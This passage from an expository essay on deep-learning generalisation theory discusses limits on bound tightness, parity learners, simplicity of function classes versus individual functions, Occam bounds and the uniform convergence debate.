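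If the true rule is itself random, a given pair of training set and function is equally likely in both cases. A bound calculated from that pair has the same value in both, so it must typically be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. For n examples in general, the figure is (V − n)/(4V), up to a small correction. Zhang and colleagues' network with three hidden layers can shatter at least 800,000 points, so the figure for 50,000 examples is about 23 percentage points.

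A bound that also accounts for the algorithm can do better, but it faces a trade-off. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with parity functions, which record whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity has a test error of either zero or 50 per cent.

Suppose the learner has n examples and favours a set of 2ⁿ parities. It succeeds when the true rule belongs to that set. When the true rule lies outside the set, some favoured parity will often still fit the n examples, and the learner returns it. Even someone who knows exactly how the learner works cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. Any method they use to estimate the test error will, for some true rule, be off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of more than 14 per cent. With 11 possible labels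 instead of two, it will be off by at least 45 points with a probability of more than 40 per cent.

A bound could still be tight for photographs. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state the data sources on which it is tight, or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out cases like the parity learner. They acknowledge that other researchers may not consider uniform tightness important, since it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network. Their theorem matters most when someone claims to explain generalisation without saying anything about the data.

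### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many explanations rely on such an assumption, which the word "simplicity" obscures. In the classical theory, a class of functions is simple if it has low capacity, and a theorem links low capacity to a small generalisation gap for any data source. The individual functions need not be simple. A class of 100 elaborate functions has the same PAC guarantee as a class of 100 straight lines. Conversely, the class of curves sin(αx) has infinite VC dimension, even though α is its only parameter.

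Newer accounts call an individual function simple if it has a low norm, a smooth shape or a short description. According to these accounts, training tends to find such functions among those with zero error, and their simplicity is a reason to expect good predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may prefer simple functions. They object to inferring good predictions from that simplicity, because they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation as the classical theorem does for classes. Which functions count as simple also depends on the language or parameters used to describe them.

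They consider three ways to close the gap. One is to assume, as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, that the world is simple, but they find this too strong to accept in general. The success of machine learning might be evidence for the assumption, but that success is what the assumption is supposed to explain.

People may also make the data simple by how they collect, classify and organise them. This is plausible for a curated set of labelled photographs, but less so for text gathered from the internet, where people do little more than identify it as language.

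The remaining option is to identify the relevant structure separately in each field. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have characteristic correlations and power-law statistics that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and others find that standard ReLU networks' preference for simplicity suits images but not tabular data. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this approach as a retreat from a general principle, but it is the easiest of the three to test.

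### The challenge from prior-weighted bounds

The Occam bound looks like a counter-example to the argument made by Sterkenburg and colleagues, because it limits the test error of each function separately, for any data source. They reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

That reply conflates two questions, whether the guarantee holds and whether any function meets its conditions. Once training has found a function that fits the data and has a short enough description, the guarantee holds without any further assumption that the world is simple. Such a function exists only if the prior suits the problem, but the classical theory has a similar limit. A small class guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but whether any function in the class fits the data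 depends on the problem. The claim that no theorem links a property of individual functions to generalisation therefore seems too strong.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are more convincing about the word "simplicity". The Occam bound works because few functions can have short descriptions. A code could assign its shortest string to an elaborate lookup table, and the guarantee would apply to that table too, so the bound is still a theorem about small classes. Similarly, they identify Wilson's version as essentially a classical method that trades fit against the capacity of a class.

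The choice of language matters less with more data. Translating a description from one general-purpose programming language to another lengthens it by at most the length of a translation program. If that program took 10,000 bits, it would add about 14 percentage points to the Occam bound with 50,000 examples, but only 0.14 points with five million.

Their objection is much stronger against explanations based on a low norm alone. Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier without its signal weight has a lower norm than the good one, but it predicts at chance. Norm-based bounds exist, but they are theorems about whole classes of low-norm functions.

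To complete the explanation from description length, its defenders would have to identify a property of the data that researchers can measure without training a network. They would then have to show that ordinary training on data with this property produces compressible functions. The property should be absent from data on which networks generalise badly. The defenders would also need a code, fixed in advance, under which the bound falls as networks widen and their test error falls.

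To refute this account, critics would have to show that many networks that generalise well have no description short enough for a useful bound. That is difficult, because failing to compress a network does not prove that no shorter description exists. Critics cannot instead rely on finding many highly compressible networks that fit large samples but predict badly, because such networks are very unlikely under the Occam bound.

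Settling the dispute over uniform convergence would require different evidence. Nagarajan and Kolter would have to find bad data sets for networks trained on real photographs and show that these sets are as probable as ordinary samples. For the spheres, the equal probability follows from symmetry, but nobody knows the distribution of photographs well enough to check it there. Defenders of uniform convergence would have to construct a substitute for such a network, prove a small bound for it, and show that its test error is close to the original network's.
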